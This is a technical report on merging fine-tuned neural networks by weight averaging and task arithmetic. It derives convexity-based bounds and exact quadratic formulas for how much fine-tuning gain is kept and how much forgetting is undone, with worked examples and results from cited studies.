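# Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models: accuracy on the fine-tuning task against losses on other data

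## Background: fine-tuning, task vectors and weight averages

Weight averaging combines several neural networks of the same design into one by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a network responds to an input. Developers mostly apply it to models trained twice, first on broad data and then on a narrower task. The second round makes a model better at the task and often worse at other things. Averaging the new weights with the old ones, or with those of models trained on other tasks, reverses part of the gain and part of the loss. Weight averaging is a form of merging, which means building one model from the weights of several. Merging has become common. Crisostomi (2026) writes in *Model Merging* that roughly 30% of the models on the Hugging Face Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, came directly from merging.

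### Weights, loss and two rounds of training

A model is trained to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong it is. The usual loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so it is 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The loss on a dataset is the average over its examples. In this report, θ denotes the list of all the model's weights and L(θ) denotes the loss they produce. Each training step computes a small change to each weight that would lower the loss on a handful of examples, then makes that change. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

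Pre-training runs the training procedure on a large general dataset and ends at weights θ₀. Fine-tuning runs it again from θ₀ on data for one task, and ends at weights θ_k for task k. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes the starting point as the only difference between fine-tuning and ordinary training, which starts from random weights.

Fine-tuning can weaken abilities that a model already had, which researchers call forgetting. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They took CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions, and fine-tuned it separately on eight image tasks, including classifying satellite photographs and traffic signs. In the smallest version they used, average accuracy on the eight tasks rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet, a general test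 of sorting photographs into categories, fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. In the largest version, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.6%.

### Three ways to combine weights

The task vector for task k is the change that fine-tuning made to every weight, τ_k = θ_k − θ₀. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the term, and current work such as Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, keeps the same definition. With it, the three common operations look like this:

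| Operation | Weights of the resulting model | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing with the pre-trained model | (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ | α between 0 and 1 |
| Averaging K fine-tuned models | (θ₁ + … + θ_K) / K | 1/K for each model |
| Task arithmetic | θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Kτ_K | any real numbers λ_k |

The other two methods are special cases of task arithmetic. A single task vector with λ₁ = α gives the mix with the pre-trained model, and K vectors with every λ_k = 1/K give the average of the fine-tuned models. When the last row is multiplied out, θ₀ has the coefficient 1 − (λ₁ + … + λ_K), so task arithmetic produces a weight average exactly when no λ_k is negative and they sum to at most one. Outside that range it extrapolates, and theorems about averages do not apply.

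Suppose a model has only two weights, with θ₀ = (2, 1), and that fine-tuning on two tasks leads to θ₁ = (6, 3) and θ₂ = (0, 5). The task vectors are τ₁ = (4, 2) and τ₂ = (−2, 4). An even mix of θ₀ and θ₁ is (4, 2). The average of θ₁ and θ₂ is (3, 4). Adding both task vectors at full strength gives (4, 7), which is θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₀. On graph paper the two averages lie on the edges of the triangle with corners θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂, and (4, 7) lies well outside it. (The two vectors here are at right angles, which is nearly what Ilharco and colleagues measured between real task vectors.)

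Averaging K models shrinks each task vector to 1/K of its length, so with eight tasks only an eighth of each change remains. Coefficients larger than 1/K keep more of each change but cause more interference, the term Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) use in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* for when a vector added for one task disturbs internal features that another task relies on. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient λ by trying values on data held back from training.

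Negative coefficients are useful too. The same team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia text.

### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

An older way to combine K models is to run all of them on the same input and average their outputs. This takes K times the computation of running a single model, whereas a weight average is a single model. The two methods generally give different outputs. For instance, the two weights in the example above could form a network that multiplies its input by each weight in turn. Given the input 1, this network outputs 18 with weights θ₁ = (6, 3) and 0 with weights θ₂ = (0, 5), which average to 9. With the averaged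 weights (3, 4), it outputs 12.

Averaging the weights and averaging the outputs give the same result if the output depends linearly on the changed weights. This would have been the case if fine-tuning had changed only the second weight. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that the two methods also agree for real classifiers if fine-tuning changes only the final layer.

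When all of a model's weights are fine-tuned, the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs has to be measured. Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one version of CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with different training settings, then tested the results on ImageNet and on five altered versions of it. Averaging the outputs scored 81.19% on ImageNet and 50.77% on the altered versions, while averaging the weights scored 79.97% and 51.45%. The best single model on ImageNet scored 80.38% and 47.83%, so the weight average was 0.41 points worse on ImageNet and 3.62 points better on the altered versions. Adding a model to the weight average only if accuracy on held-out data did not drop gave 81.03% and 50.75%, close to output averaging on both.

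### What "out-of-distribution" can mean

Data are in-distribution (ID) for a merged model if they come from the same source as the data used to fine-tune one of its ingredients. All other data are out-of-distribution (OOD). Studies of merging use "OOD" for at least three different things.

Some papers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to mean shifted versions of the same task. The standard example is a group of five ImageNet variants: new photographs collected to resemble the original test set (ImageNet-V2), renditions such as paintings and sculptures (ImageNet-R), sketches (ImageNet Sketch), objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet), and photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong (ImageNet-A). Wortsman and colleagues (2021) avoid the labels "in-distribution" (ID) and OOD even for these datasets, because the original test set is also, strictly, out of distribution for a pre-trained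 model that never trained on ImageNet data.

Others mean tasks that no ingredient was trained on. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) calls a task "out-of-domain" if the merge did not include its vector. Still others mean general abilities that the model had before fine-tuning, such as CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet in the traffic-sign case. Crisostomi describes merging with the base model as a common but little-studied remedy for such losses, and cites language models that were fine-tuned on animal sounds or robotics and then recovered their ability to follow instructions through merging.

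A good result on one of these may not carry over to the others. A shifted version of ImageNet shares categories with the fine-tuning data, so some of what the model learned still helps. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but lowered it on the other four sets. On a task that no ingredient was trained on, θ₀ may have been weak already, so moving back toward it may restore very little. Setting α = 0 completely restores any general ability that θ₀ had, so the only uncertainty is how much accuracy on the fine-tuning task must be given up to recover that ability.

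### KL divergence

Measuring accuracy or loss requires labelled data for each ability being checked. KL divergence compares the output probabilities of two models, so it can be computed on any inputs, labelled or not. If one model gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂, … and the other gives them q₁, q₂, …, then KL(p‖q) is the sum of p_i · ln(p_i / q_i) over the answers.

On a yes-or-no question, the pre-trained model might give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the fine-tuned model 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the pre-trained one is then 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two models gave the same probabilities, and it can never be negative. Swapping the models gives about 0.51, because the divergence weights each answer by the probability that the first-named model gives it. The value grows without limit as the second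 model's probability for an answer approaches zero while the first model's stays fixed above zero. A KL penalty adds such a term to the fine-tuning loss, which penalizes output probabilities that differ from the pre-trained model's.

This is a distance between behaviours, which can differ sharply from the distance between weights. In the two-weight network, the weights (6, 3) and (−6, −3) are far apart, but both multiply every input by 18.

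### Convexity and linear mode connectivity

The same pair shows how averaging can go wrong. If the right multiplier is 18, (6, 3) and (−6, −3) are both perfect models, but their average is (0, 0), a network that outputs zero for every input.

Convexity is the property that rules this out. A loss is convex if, for any two weight settings θ_A and θ_B and any α between 0 and 1,

L((1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B) ≤ (1 − α)L(θ_A) + αL(θ_B).

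The loss can be plotted as the height of a surface over the space of weights. If the loss is convex, the surface is shaped like a bowl, and a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. For example, if the loss is the squared distance from θ₁ = (6, 3), it is 20 at θ₀ = (2, 1) and 0 at θ₁. The line between those two points on the surface has height 10 at its middle, while the loss there, at (4, 2), is 5. The Jensen bound extends this to any number of models: the loss at their averaged weights is at most the average of their losses.

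The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, but it often stays low along certain straight lines, a finding called linear mode connectivity. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) made two copies of an image classifier, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and tested 30 evenly spaced mixes of their trained weights. They defined the barrier as the highest error along the line minus the mean error of its two ends, and treated anything under 2% as zero. When the copies split at the random starting weights, error between them rose to the level of guessing in every network but the smallest. The barrier vanished if the copies first shared enough training, which was 3% of the run for a small classifier and 20% for a larger one trained on ImageNet.

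*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found no loss barrier on the straight line between two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between two models trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. On clip-art images, the fine-tuned pair ended 178 units apart in weight space and the other pair 822. On chest X-rays, the two distances were much closer, at 200 and 255. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) stresses that independently trained networks can be connected by a curved low-loss path and still have a severe barrier at the midpoint of the straight line between them, which is where their average lies.

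Measuring a barrier as the highest loss on the path minus the mean loss of the two ends works for twin models, which have similar losses. It doesn't work for a model and its own ancestor, because fine-tuning is meant to make their losses differ. In the bowl above, the mean of the ends is 10 and the highest loss on the line is 20, at θ₀, so this method gives a barrier of 10 even though the loss falls all the way from θ₀ to the other end. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) instead measures how far the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends, which gives zero here.

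Recent tests on language models support the general picture, with exceptions. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) tested the straight lines in weight space between models and their bases. Four models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights passed. They had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Two models that had gone through further pre-training, one on code and one on mathematics, failed badly. *Diffract* (2026) mixed the weights of pairs of models trained from a common model on different subjects, each for a further 20 billion tokens (word fragments). It compared each mix's score with a straight-line interpolation between the scores of the two models in the pair. Mixes scored worse than the interpolation if the common model had seen only 20 billion tokens, about the same at 400 billion, and better at 4 trillion,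 clearly so for the model with 7 billion weights. Training directly on the combined data beat mixing throughout.

Further pre-training broke the low-loss straight path between models' weights in one study but not in the other. The endpoints were a model and its base in one study and two models from the same base in the other, which may matter, as may the amount of training since the split. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) is about right that a long shared training history makes linear interpolation between two models plausible but doesn't guarantee that it will work for any given pair.

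### The rate of exchange

Write θ_α for the mix (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, L_ID for the loss on the fine-tuning task, and L_OOD for the loss on some other data where fine-tuning did harm. Two fractions then describe the trade:

- share of the ID gain given up = [L_ID(θ_α) − L_ID(θ₁)] / [L_ID(θ₀) − L_ID(θ₁)]
- share of the OOD harm undone = [L_OOD(θ₁) − L_OOD(θ_α)] / [L_OOD(θ₁) − L_OOD(θ₀)]

Both fractions are zero for the fine-tuned model and one for the pre-trained model. If both losses were linear in α, each fraction would equal 1 − α, and recovering a tenth of the harm would mean giving up a tenth of the gain. Using the fine-tuned model with probability α and the pre-trained model otherwise already achieves this trade-off, as Wortsman and colleagues (2021) observe for accuracy. Weight averaging is therefore useful only if it recovers a larger fraction of the harm than it gives up of the gain. The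 question is how much larger, on which kind of OOD data, and whether anyone can know before measuring.

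## Proofs for convex losses: what averaging keeps and what it undoes

If the losses are convex in the weights, mixing a fine-tuned model with its pre-trained model removes at least as large a share of the OOD harm as of the ID gain. This follows from the Jensen bound and holds for any data. Under stronger assumptions, an exact formula gives the shares that remain, and an even mix keeps 75% of the gain and 25% of the harm. Fine-tuning all the weights of a neural network breaks the convexity assumption, so these results are not guaranteed to hold for most real merges, but they provide a baseline for judging measurements.

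### The Jensen bound

Take models with weights θ₁, …, θ_K, one of which may be the pre-trained model. Choose coefficients λ₁, …, λ_K that are non-negative and sum to one, and write θ̄ for the weighted average λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Kθ_K. For a convex loss L,

L(θ̄) ≤ λ₁L(θ₁) + … + λ_KL(θ_K).

The proof uses the fact that a convex surface never falls below its tangent plane. Let ∇L(θ̄) be the gradient at θ̄, which lists the slope of the loss in each weight. The tangent plane at θ̄ then gives, for every model i,

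L(θ_i) ≥ L(θ̄) + ∇L(θ̄)·(θ_i − θ̄).

Multiply each of these inequalities by its λ_i and add them up. The left sides add up to the weighted average of the losses. On the right, L(θ̄) keeps its full size because the coefficients sum to one, and the slope terms cancel because the weighted differences θ_i − θ̄ add up to zero. What remains is the bound. A negative λ_i would reverse the inequality for that model, so the proof needs every coefficient to be non-negative. (Where the surface has a corner at θ̄, any plane that touches it there from below will do in place of the tangent.)

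Most losses are convex in a model's outputs, which is a weaker property than convexity in its weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is minus the log probability of the correct answer. It is convex in the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, and KL(p‖q) is convex in the scores that produce q. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) conclude in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that the Jensen bound holds for averaged outputs if the loss is convex in the outputs, and for averaged weights if the outputs are also an affine function of the weights (linear plus a constant).

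Linear regression meets that condition, as do classifiers whose fine-tuning changed only the final layer and linearized networks, whose output is replaced with a linear approximation around θ₀. *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (2025) proves the bound for linearized models and also limits how much averaging can help. Averaging can lower the loss below the ingredients' mean loss by at most γ/2 times the mean squared distance between their scores and the averaged model's scores, where γ is the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the scores. For cross-entropy, γ is at most ½. Averaging models that give nearly the same scores therefore barely lowers the loss below that mean.

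### Applying the bound to each kind of data

The proof never refers to the data on which the models trained, so it applies separately to every loss that is convex in the weights. For the mix θ_α it gives

L_ID(θ_α) ≤ (1 − α)L_ID(θ₀) + αL_ID(θ₁)

L_OOD(θ_α) ≤ (1 − α)L_OOD(θ₀) + αL_OOD(θ₁).

Suppose fine-tuning lowered the ID loss and raised the OOD loss. Substituting the two lines into the fractions that define the rate of exchange shows that the weight average gives up at most 1 − α of the ID gain and undoes at least 1 − α of the OOD harm. So for convex losses, averaging the weights is never a worse trade than switching between the models at random, where both shares are exactly 1 − α. This result holds even if the OOD data don't resemble the fine-tuning data.

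The bound is less reassuring with several fine-tuned models, because its right-hand side includes each model's loss on the other models' tasks, which can be high even when its loss on its own task is low. A small regression problem shows how bad this can get. A model with weights (a, b) predicts ax₁ + bx₂ from the input (x₁, x₂), and its loss is half the squared error. Each of two tasks has one example, with correct output 10. The input is (10, −10) for Task 1 and (0, 10) for Task 2.

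| Weights | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: (1, 0) | 0 | 50 |
| Model 2: (0, 1) | 200 | 0 |
| Mean of the two losses (the Jensen bound) | 100 | 25 |
| Averaged weights: (½, ½) | 50 | 12.5 |
| A model that fits both tasks: (2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The averaged model satisfies the bound on both tasks but still fails on both. Multiplying every input and output by ten multiplies every non-zero loss by a hundred, while each fine-tuned model still fits its own task perfectly.

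Xu, Li and Zhang (2025) proved in *Scalable Model Merging with Progressive Layer-wise Distillation* that no merging rule that uses only the weights avoids this. For any two different linear models and any such rule, they construct two datasets on which the original models have almost no loss, the merged model has an arbitrarily large loss, and another linear model fits both datasets. They choose the datasets after computing the merged model, which may seem unfair, since in practice the data come first and the models are trained on them.

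A second theorem addresses this objection by using a classifier that depends only on the training points nearest its boundary. Suppose the classifiers for two tasks have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), with no constant term, and call an input positive when the weighted sum is above zero. Adding the positive point (2, −102) to the first task leaves its classifier unchanged, because the point lies outside the margin on the correct side. But the averaged classifier gives the point a score of −50, which is badly wrong. Both theorems describe worst cases, as Xu and colleagues stress, and don't contradict the success of such rules in practice. But they show that someone with only the weights can't know how large the right-hand side of the Jensen bound is.

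Jung, Lee and colleagues (2024) examine the same terms for two fine-tuned models in *SyMerge*. For an even average, the loss on task j is at most ½L_j(θ_i) + ½L_j(θ_j). If the vector for task i has no effect on task j, then L_j(θ_i) equals L_j(θ₀), and this bound is halfway between the pre-trained and fine-tuned losses. If the vector for task i lowers the loss on task j by ε, the bound falls by ε/2. They conclude that the merged model is better in the second case, but they have shown only that the bound is lower, and the loss itself could still be higher.

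Their experiments support the claim better than the proof does. Across 20 image tasks, they measured how well each task's classifier worked on features from models fine-tuned for other tasks. This had a correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy on that task of models made by averaging pairs. The proof also assumes that averaging the weights averages the outputs, which is only approximately true of a neural network. For seven pairs of tasks, Jung and colleagues compared the outputs of the averaged model with the average of the two models' outputs and found cosine similarities of 0.85 to 1.00, where 1 means the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores differences in length, so this is a partial check.

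### The exact gap for quadratic losses

The Jensen bound gives no estimate of how far the averaged model's loss falls below the mean loss. That gap depends on the loss's curvature in each weight direction, which is described by the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic, a step v from its minimum raises it by exactly ½‖v‖²_H, where ‖v‖²_H = v·Hv.

A quadratic loss has the same H everywhere, so its expansion around θ̄ has no terms beyond the second:

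L(θ_i) = L(θ̄) + ∇L(θ̄)·(θ_i − θ̄) + ½‖θ_i − θ̄‖²_H.

Taking the weighted average over the models cancels the slope terms, as in the proof of the bound, and leaves

λ₁L(θ₁) + … + λ_KL(θ_K) − L(θ̄) = ½(λ₁‖θ₁ − θ̄‖²_H + … + λ_K‖θ_K − θ̄‖²_H).

For two models mixed with shares 1 − α and α, the right side is ½α(1 − α)‖θ_A − θ_B‖²_H. In the regression example, the even average had a loss of 50 on task 1, which is 50 below the bound of 100. The formula gives the same gap. The two models' predictions on that task differ by 20, so ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²_H is 400, and at α = ½ the right side is an eighth of this, or 50.

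Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, derive the same expression for the gap and rewrite it as a sum over directions in weight space. Each direction contributes half its curvature times the variance of the models' positions along it, so the gap is zero when the models differ only in directions where the loss is flat. To enlarge this gap, which they call the "merging gain", they sort datasets into groups that pull the weights in conflicting directions and fine-tune a separate model on each group.

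Calling this gap a "gain" is a little misleading. If two ingredients move the same distance in opposite directions along a steep direction, the gap widens only because the ingredients have become worse. Their average and its loss stay the same. A user cares about L(θ̄), and for a quadratic loss the even average of two models has a lower loss than the better of them only if ¼‖θ_A − θ_B‖²_H exceeds the difference between their losses. Two models of similar quality that disagree in steep directions easily meet this condition. A fine-tuned model and its pre-trained ancestor, tested on the fine-tuning task, usually won't, because one is much worse than the other.

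Choi and Kim fine-tuned four copies of a 3-billion-weight vision-language model on different groups of datasets. The copies' losses ranged from 1.99 to 2.47, with a mean of 2.20. The merged model's loss was 1.97, well below the mean but only slightly below the best copy's. They also tested ten paths, each between two copies or between a copy and the merged model. On all ten, the loss stayed at or below a straight-line interpolation between the losses at the two ends. A convex loss would behave the same way, although the network's loss is not convex.

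The plain average would also minimize the total loss across tasks if each task's loss were a bowl centred on its own fine-tuned model, with the same curvature for every task. When curvatures differ, the best compromise lies closer than the plain average to the models whose losses rise more steeply. Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, recover the plain average by running gradient descent on the squared distance to each fine-tuned model in turn, with step sizes 1, ½, ⅓ and so on.

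### One task vector: how much gain for how much harm

The quadratic formula turns the Jensen bound's "at least" and "at most" into exact percentages for a mix of θ₀ and θ₁, given three assumptions:

1. Both L_ID and L_OOD are quadratic along the line from θ₀ to θ₁.
2. The fine-tuned model θ₁ has the lowest L_ID on that line.
3. The pre-trained model θ₀ has the lowest L_OOD on that line.

The mix is at distance (1 − α)τ from θ₁ and ατ from θ₀, where τ is the task vector. Let H_ID and H_OOD be the two Hessians. Then

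L_ID(θ_α) − L_ID(θ₁) = ½(1 − α)²‖τ‖²_{H_ID}

L_OOD(θ_α) − L_OOD(θ₀) = ½α²‖τ‖²_{H_OOD}.

Setting α = 0 in the first line gives the whole ID gain, ½‖τ‖²_{H_ID}. The mix loses a share (1 − α)² of this gain and keeps 1 − (1 − α)² = 2α − α². Setting α = 1 in the second line gives the whole OOD harm, and the mix keeps a share α² of it. The curvatures cancel in these shares, so under these assumptions the shares are the same for mild and severe forgetting.

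| α | ID gain kept (2α − α²) | OOD harm left (α²) | Jensen: least gain kept, most harm left | Harm undone ÷ gain given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% | 80% | 9 |

These numbers are derived from the three assumptions, not measured. The last column, which equals (1 + α)/(1 − α), is the share of the harm undone divided by the share of the gain given up, so a value above 1 is better than an even exchange. The ratio is highest for small steps back from the fine-tuned model, where the ID loss is at its minimum and barely rises, while the OOD loss is at its steepest. At α = 0.9, the mix gives up 1% of the gain and undoes 19% of the harm.

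The third assumption is most plausible when the OOD data are the pre-training data. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) makes this assumption in a linear model of forgetting, where pre-training finds the weights that fit the pre-training task exactly and fine-tuning starts from them without access to the old data. There is no such reason to expect θ₀ to be optimal for sketches of ImageNet categories or for a language that was rare in pre-training.

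*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides evidence on the first assumption. It compares a quadratic prediction of the pre-training loss after fine-tuning on program code with the observed loss. The prediction was usually too high. It was close for short runs and small learning rates (the size of each training step), and became less accurate as either increased. If the quadratic is accurate near θ₀ but too high at θ₁, the full harm is smaller than predicted, so a small α leaves more than α² of it. For example, if the prediction were twice the true harm, α = 0.2 would leave about 8% of the harm instead of 4%.

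The second assumption can fail in two ways. If fine-tuning stopped before reaching the minimum of L_ID, the loss is still falling at θ₁, and the mix keeps between α and 2α − α² of the gain. If fine-tuning overfit, going past the minimum for new data from the same task, the mix keeps more than 2α − α² of the gain and can outperform the fine-tuned model on its own task.

### When an intermediate mix is best on the OOD data

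Dropping the third assumption adds a first-order term. Let g be the gradient of L_OOD at θ₀, and write h for ‖τ‖²_{H_OOD}, which is positive unless the loss is flat in this direction. The OOD loss along the line is then

L_OOD(θ_α) = L_OOD(θ₀) + α(g·τ) + ½α²h.

The first small step from θ₀ toward the fine-tuned model lowers the OOD loss if g·τ is negative and raises it if g·τ is positive. Early fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient of the ID loss, so g·τ tends to be negative if the ID and OOD losses have similar gradients at θ₀, as one would expect when the OOD data come from a shifted version of the same task. It tends to be positive if the gradients conflict.

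When g·τ is negative, the loss falls until α* = −(g·τ)/h and rises afterwards. An intermediate mix has a lower loss than both endpoints exactly when 0 < α* < 1, that is, when 0 < −g·τ < h.

| Slope at θ₀ | Best α for the OOD data | Fine-tuned model compared with θ₀ on OOD data |
|---|---|---|
| g·τ ≥ 0 | 0 | worse |
| −g·τ between 0 and h/2 | α*, below ½ | worse |
| −g·τ between h/2 and h | α*, above ½ | better, though the mix is better still |
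| −g·τ ≥ h | 1 | better |

For example, suppose h = 2 and g·τ = −0.6. Full fine-tuning raises the OOD loss by 0.4. A mix with α = 0.3 lowers it by 0.09 relative to θ₀, so it undoes more than 100% of the harm. At α = 0.6 the OOD loss is back at its original value, and if the first two assumptions still hold, the mix keeps 84% of the ID gain. Someone who tested only the two endpoints would see what looks like an unavoidable conflict between the tasks, although most of the ID gain was available without raising the OOD loss.

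When g·τ is positive, the trade is worse than in the earlier table. The harm rises from the first step, and the share of it left in the mix lies between α² and α, approaching α as the slope grows relative to the curvature. The Jensen bound of α cannot be tightened for convex losses in general, because a loss that is linear along the path reaches it.

### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Averaging K models fine-tuned from the same θ₀ with equal weights gives θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τ_K)/K. We keep the quadratic assumptions, with θ_k at the minimum of task k's loss and θ₀ at the minimum of the OOD loss. We also assume that each vector added alone to θ₀ raises the OOD loss by the same amount D, that the vectors are orthogonal under H_OOD (τ_i·H_OOD τ_j = 0 for any two different tasks), and that adding one task's vector does not change the loss on any other task.

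On its own task, each vector then has the same effect as mixing its model alone with θ₀ at α = 1/K, so the task keeps 2/K − 1/K² = (2K − 1)/K² of its gain. On the OOD data, each of the K vectors contributes D/K², for a total of D/K.

If the vectors instead coincide in the directions that hurt performance on the OOD data, averaging them leaves the harmful change at full size, so the harm stays at D for any number of models K.

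| Models averaged | Gain kept on each task | OOD harm, vectors at right angles | OOD harm, vectors coinciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 44% | 25% | 100% |
| 8 | 23% | 12.5% | 100% |

Harm here is a percentage of the harm from one fine-tuned model alone, and these figures, too, follow from the assumptions. Real vectors should fall between the last two columns. If every pair has the same correlation ρ in the OOD curvature, the remaining harm is D(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), which never falls below ρD. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) derives a floor of the same form by treating the fine-tuned weights as random draws with variance σ² and correlation ρ. The variance of their average approaches σ²ρ as the number of models grows. The paper presents this as an upper limit on how many models one can usefully merge. The derivation supports diminishing returns,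 but it doesn't show that adding another model makes the result worse.

The near-right angles that Ilharco and colleagues measured between task vectors are only tentative evidence that the more favourable column applies, because ordinary angles treat every weight direction alike and the OOD loss may depend on only a few. The task vectors (4, 2) and (−2, 4) from the earlier example have the average (1, 3). If the OOD harm is half the squared length of the vector, it is 10 for each vector and 5 for the average, so averaging halves it. If the harm is instead half the square of the second weight, it is 2 and 8 for the two vectors, with a mean of 5, and 4.5 for the average. Averaging then removes only a tenth of the mean harm, although the angle between the vectors is the same.

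For any loss, the averaged model's squared distance from θ₀ is at most the mean of the ingredients' squared distances. This follows from the Jensen bound, because squared distance from θ₀ is a convex function of the weights. Choi and Kim found that their merged model was also 2.4 to 2.9 times closer to θ₀ than a model trained on all the data together. The inequality does not imply this, because it compares the merged model only with its ingredients.

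### Coefficients that sum to more than one

Keeping 23% of each gain is a poor result for a model meant to do eight tasks, so people use task arithmetic with larger coefficients. Xu and colleagues gave every task vector a coefficient of 0.3 in their experiments with eight models. These coefficients sum to 2.4, which leaves θ₀ with a coefficient of 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. The proof of the Jensen bound multiplies an inequality by each coefficient, so it fails here because a negative coefficient reverses the inequality.

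Under the assumptions of the previous table, a common coefficient λ keeps 2λ − λ² of each task's gain. The OOD harm is Kλ²D for vectors at right angles and (Kλ)²D for vectors that coincide where they do harm. For eight tasks:

| λ | Coefficient of θ₀ | Gain kept on each task | OOD harm, right angles | OOD harm, coinciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0 | 23% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 0.3 | −1.4 | 51% | 72% | 576% |
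| 1 | −7 | 100% | 800% | 6,400% |

The trade-off in the middle row can be good or terrible, depending on how much the vectors overlap. Finding out which requires some data from outside the tasks.

Convexity still has something to offer here, but it now gives limits in the unwelcome direction. Let S be the sum of the coefficients, greater than one, with no λ_k negative. Let m be the average of the fine-tuned models with coefficients λ_k/S. The task-arithmetic model is then θ₀ + S(m − θ₀), which lies on the line from θ₀ through m, beyond m. Since m is a mix of θ₀ and this more distant model, with a share of 1/S for the latter, convexity gives an upper bound on L(m). Rearranging it yields

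L(θ₀ + S(m − θ₀)) ≥ L(θ₀) + S[L(m) − L(θ₀)].

The extrapolated model does at least S times as much harm as the average m on OOD data where m does harm, and its gain is at most S times as large as m's on a task where m brings a gain. With eight tasks at 0.3, S is 2.4. The table is consistent with both limits, since the harm rises nearly sixfold, from 12.5% to 72%, while the gain rises a little over twofold, from 23% to 51%.

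Subtracting a task vector also produces a model that isn't an average of θ₀ and θ₁, and here the reversed inequality can be useful. For any positive β, θ₀ is a mix of θ₀ − βτ and θ₁. The same argument then shows that subtraction raises the loss on the fine-tuning task by at least β times the gain from fine-tuning. This increase is the goal if the task was to produce toxic comments. Ilharco and colleagues got the effect they wanted with GPT-2, but the inequality didn't guarantee it because GPT-2's loss isn't convex. Convexity also doesn't limit the side effects of subtraction on other data, even in a linear model.

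### Loss and accuracy

Every result so far concerns loss, but most studies of merging report accuracy. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer gets the highest score, so it jumps when that changes and is flat everywhere else. The classification error is therefore not convex, even for a linear classifier.

With a convex loss, averaging the weights is guaranteed to give a loss no higher than switching between the models at random, but the guarantee does not cover accuracy. For example, suppose a linear classifier has two weights, each equal to the score on one of two test examples, and is right when the score is positive. Model A has scores 1 and −3, and model B has scores −3 and 1, so each gets one example right. Averaging the weights gives a score of −1 on both. The cross-entropy falls from 1.68 for each model to 1.31 for the average, as the Jensen bound requires, but accuracy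 falls from 50% to zero. Switching between the models at random would have kept accuracy at 50%.

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, studied the same divergence for averaged outputs. They proved that, when models have equal expected quality, each added model improves the ensemble's expected performance if and only if the loss is convex. In one experiment, they trained a small network to tell melanomas from benign growths in skin images and averaged the outputs of many randomly thinned copies of it. Cross-entropy fell steadily as they added copies, but accuracy over the whole test set had no clear trend. Accuracy rose on images that a very large ensemble would classify correctly and fell on the rest, because averaging removed the random variation that sometimes made a single copy right by luck.

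Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler point out that if more than half of the classifiers are right on every example, their majority vote makes no mistakes. Averaging their scores lacks this guarantee, because one confidently wrong model can outweigh two that are right. For example, scores of 1, 1 and −3 have a mean of −⅓. For models with linear outputs, averaging the weights averages the scores, so it can fail in the same way.

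A low loss puts an upper limit on the error rate. When a classifier's top answer is wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so that example adds at least ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total loss. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. By the Jensen bound, if a set of linear models has an average loss of 0.07 on some data, their weight average is wrong on at most about 10% of it. Once the average loss reaches 0.69, the limit is 100% and is uninformative. Forgetting raises the OOD loss, so the limit is weakest on OOD data, where a developer would most want it.

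Loss on one dataset can also be a bad guide to scores on others. After one pass through the data, Choi and Kim's merged vision-language model had a loss of 1.17 on the full training mixture, against 0.56 for a model trained jointly on the whole mixture. The merged model still did better on held-out benchmarks. With eight merged models instead of four, the average score over five runs was 57.0, against 54.4 for joint training. About four fifths of that difference came from two of the eight benchmarks. On one of these, which tests open-ended answers about images, joint training had made the model's replies too short.

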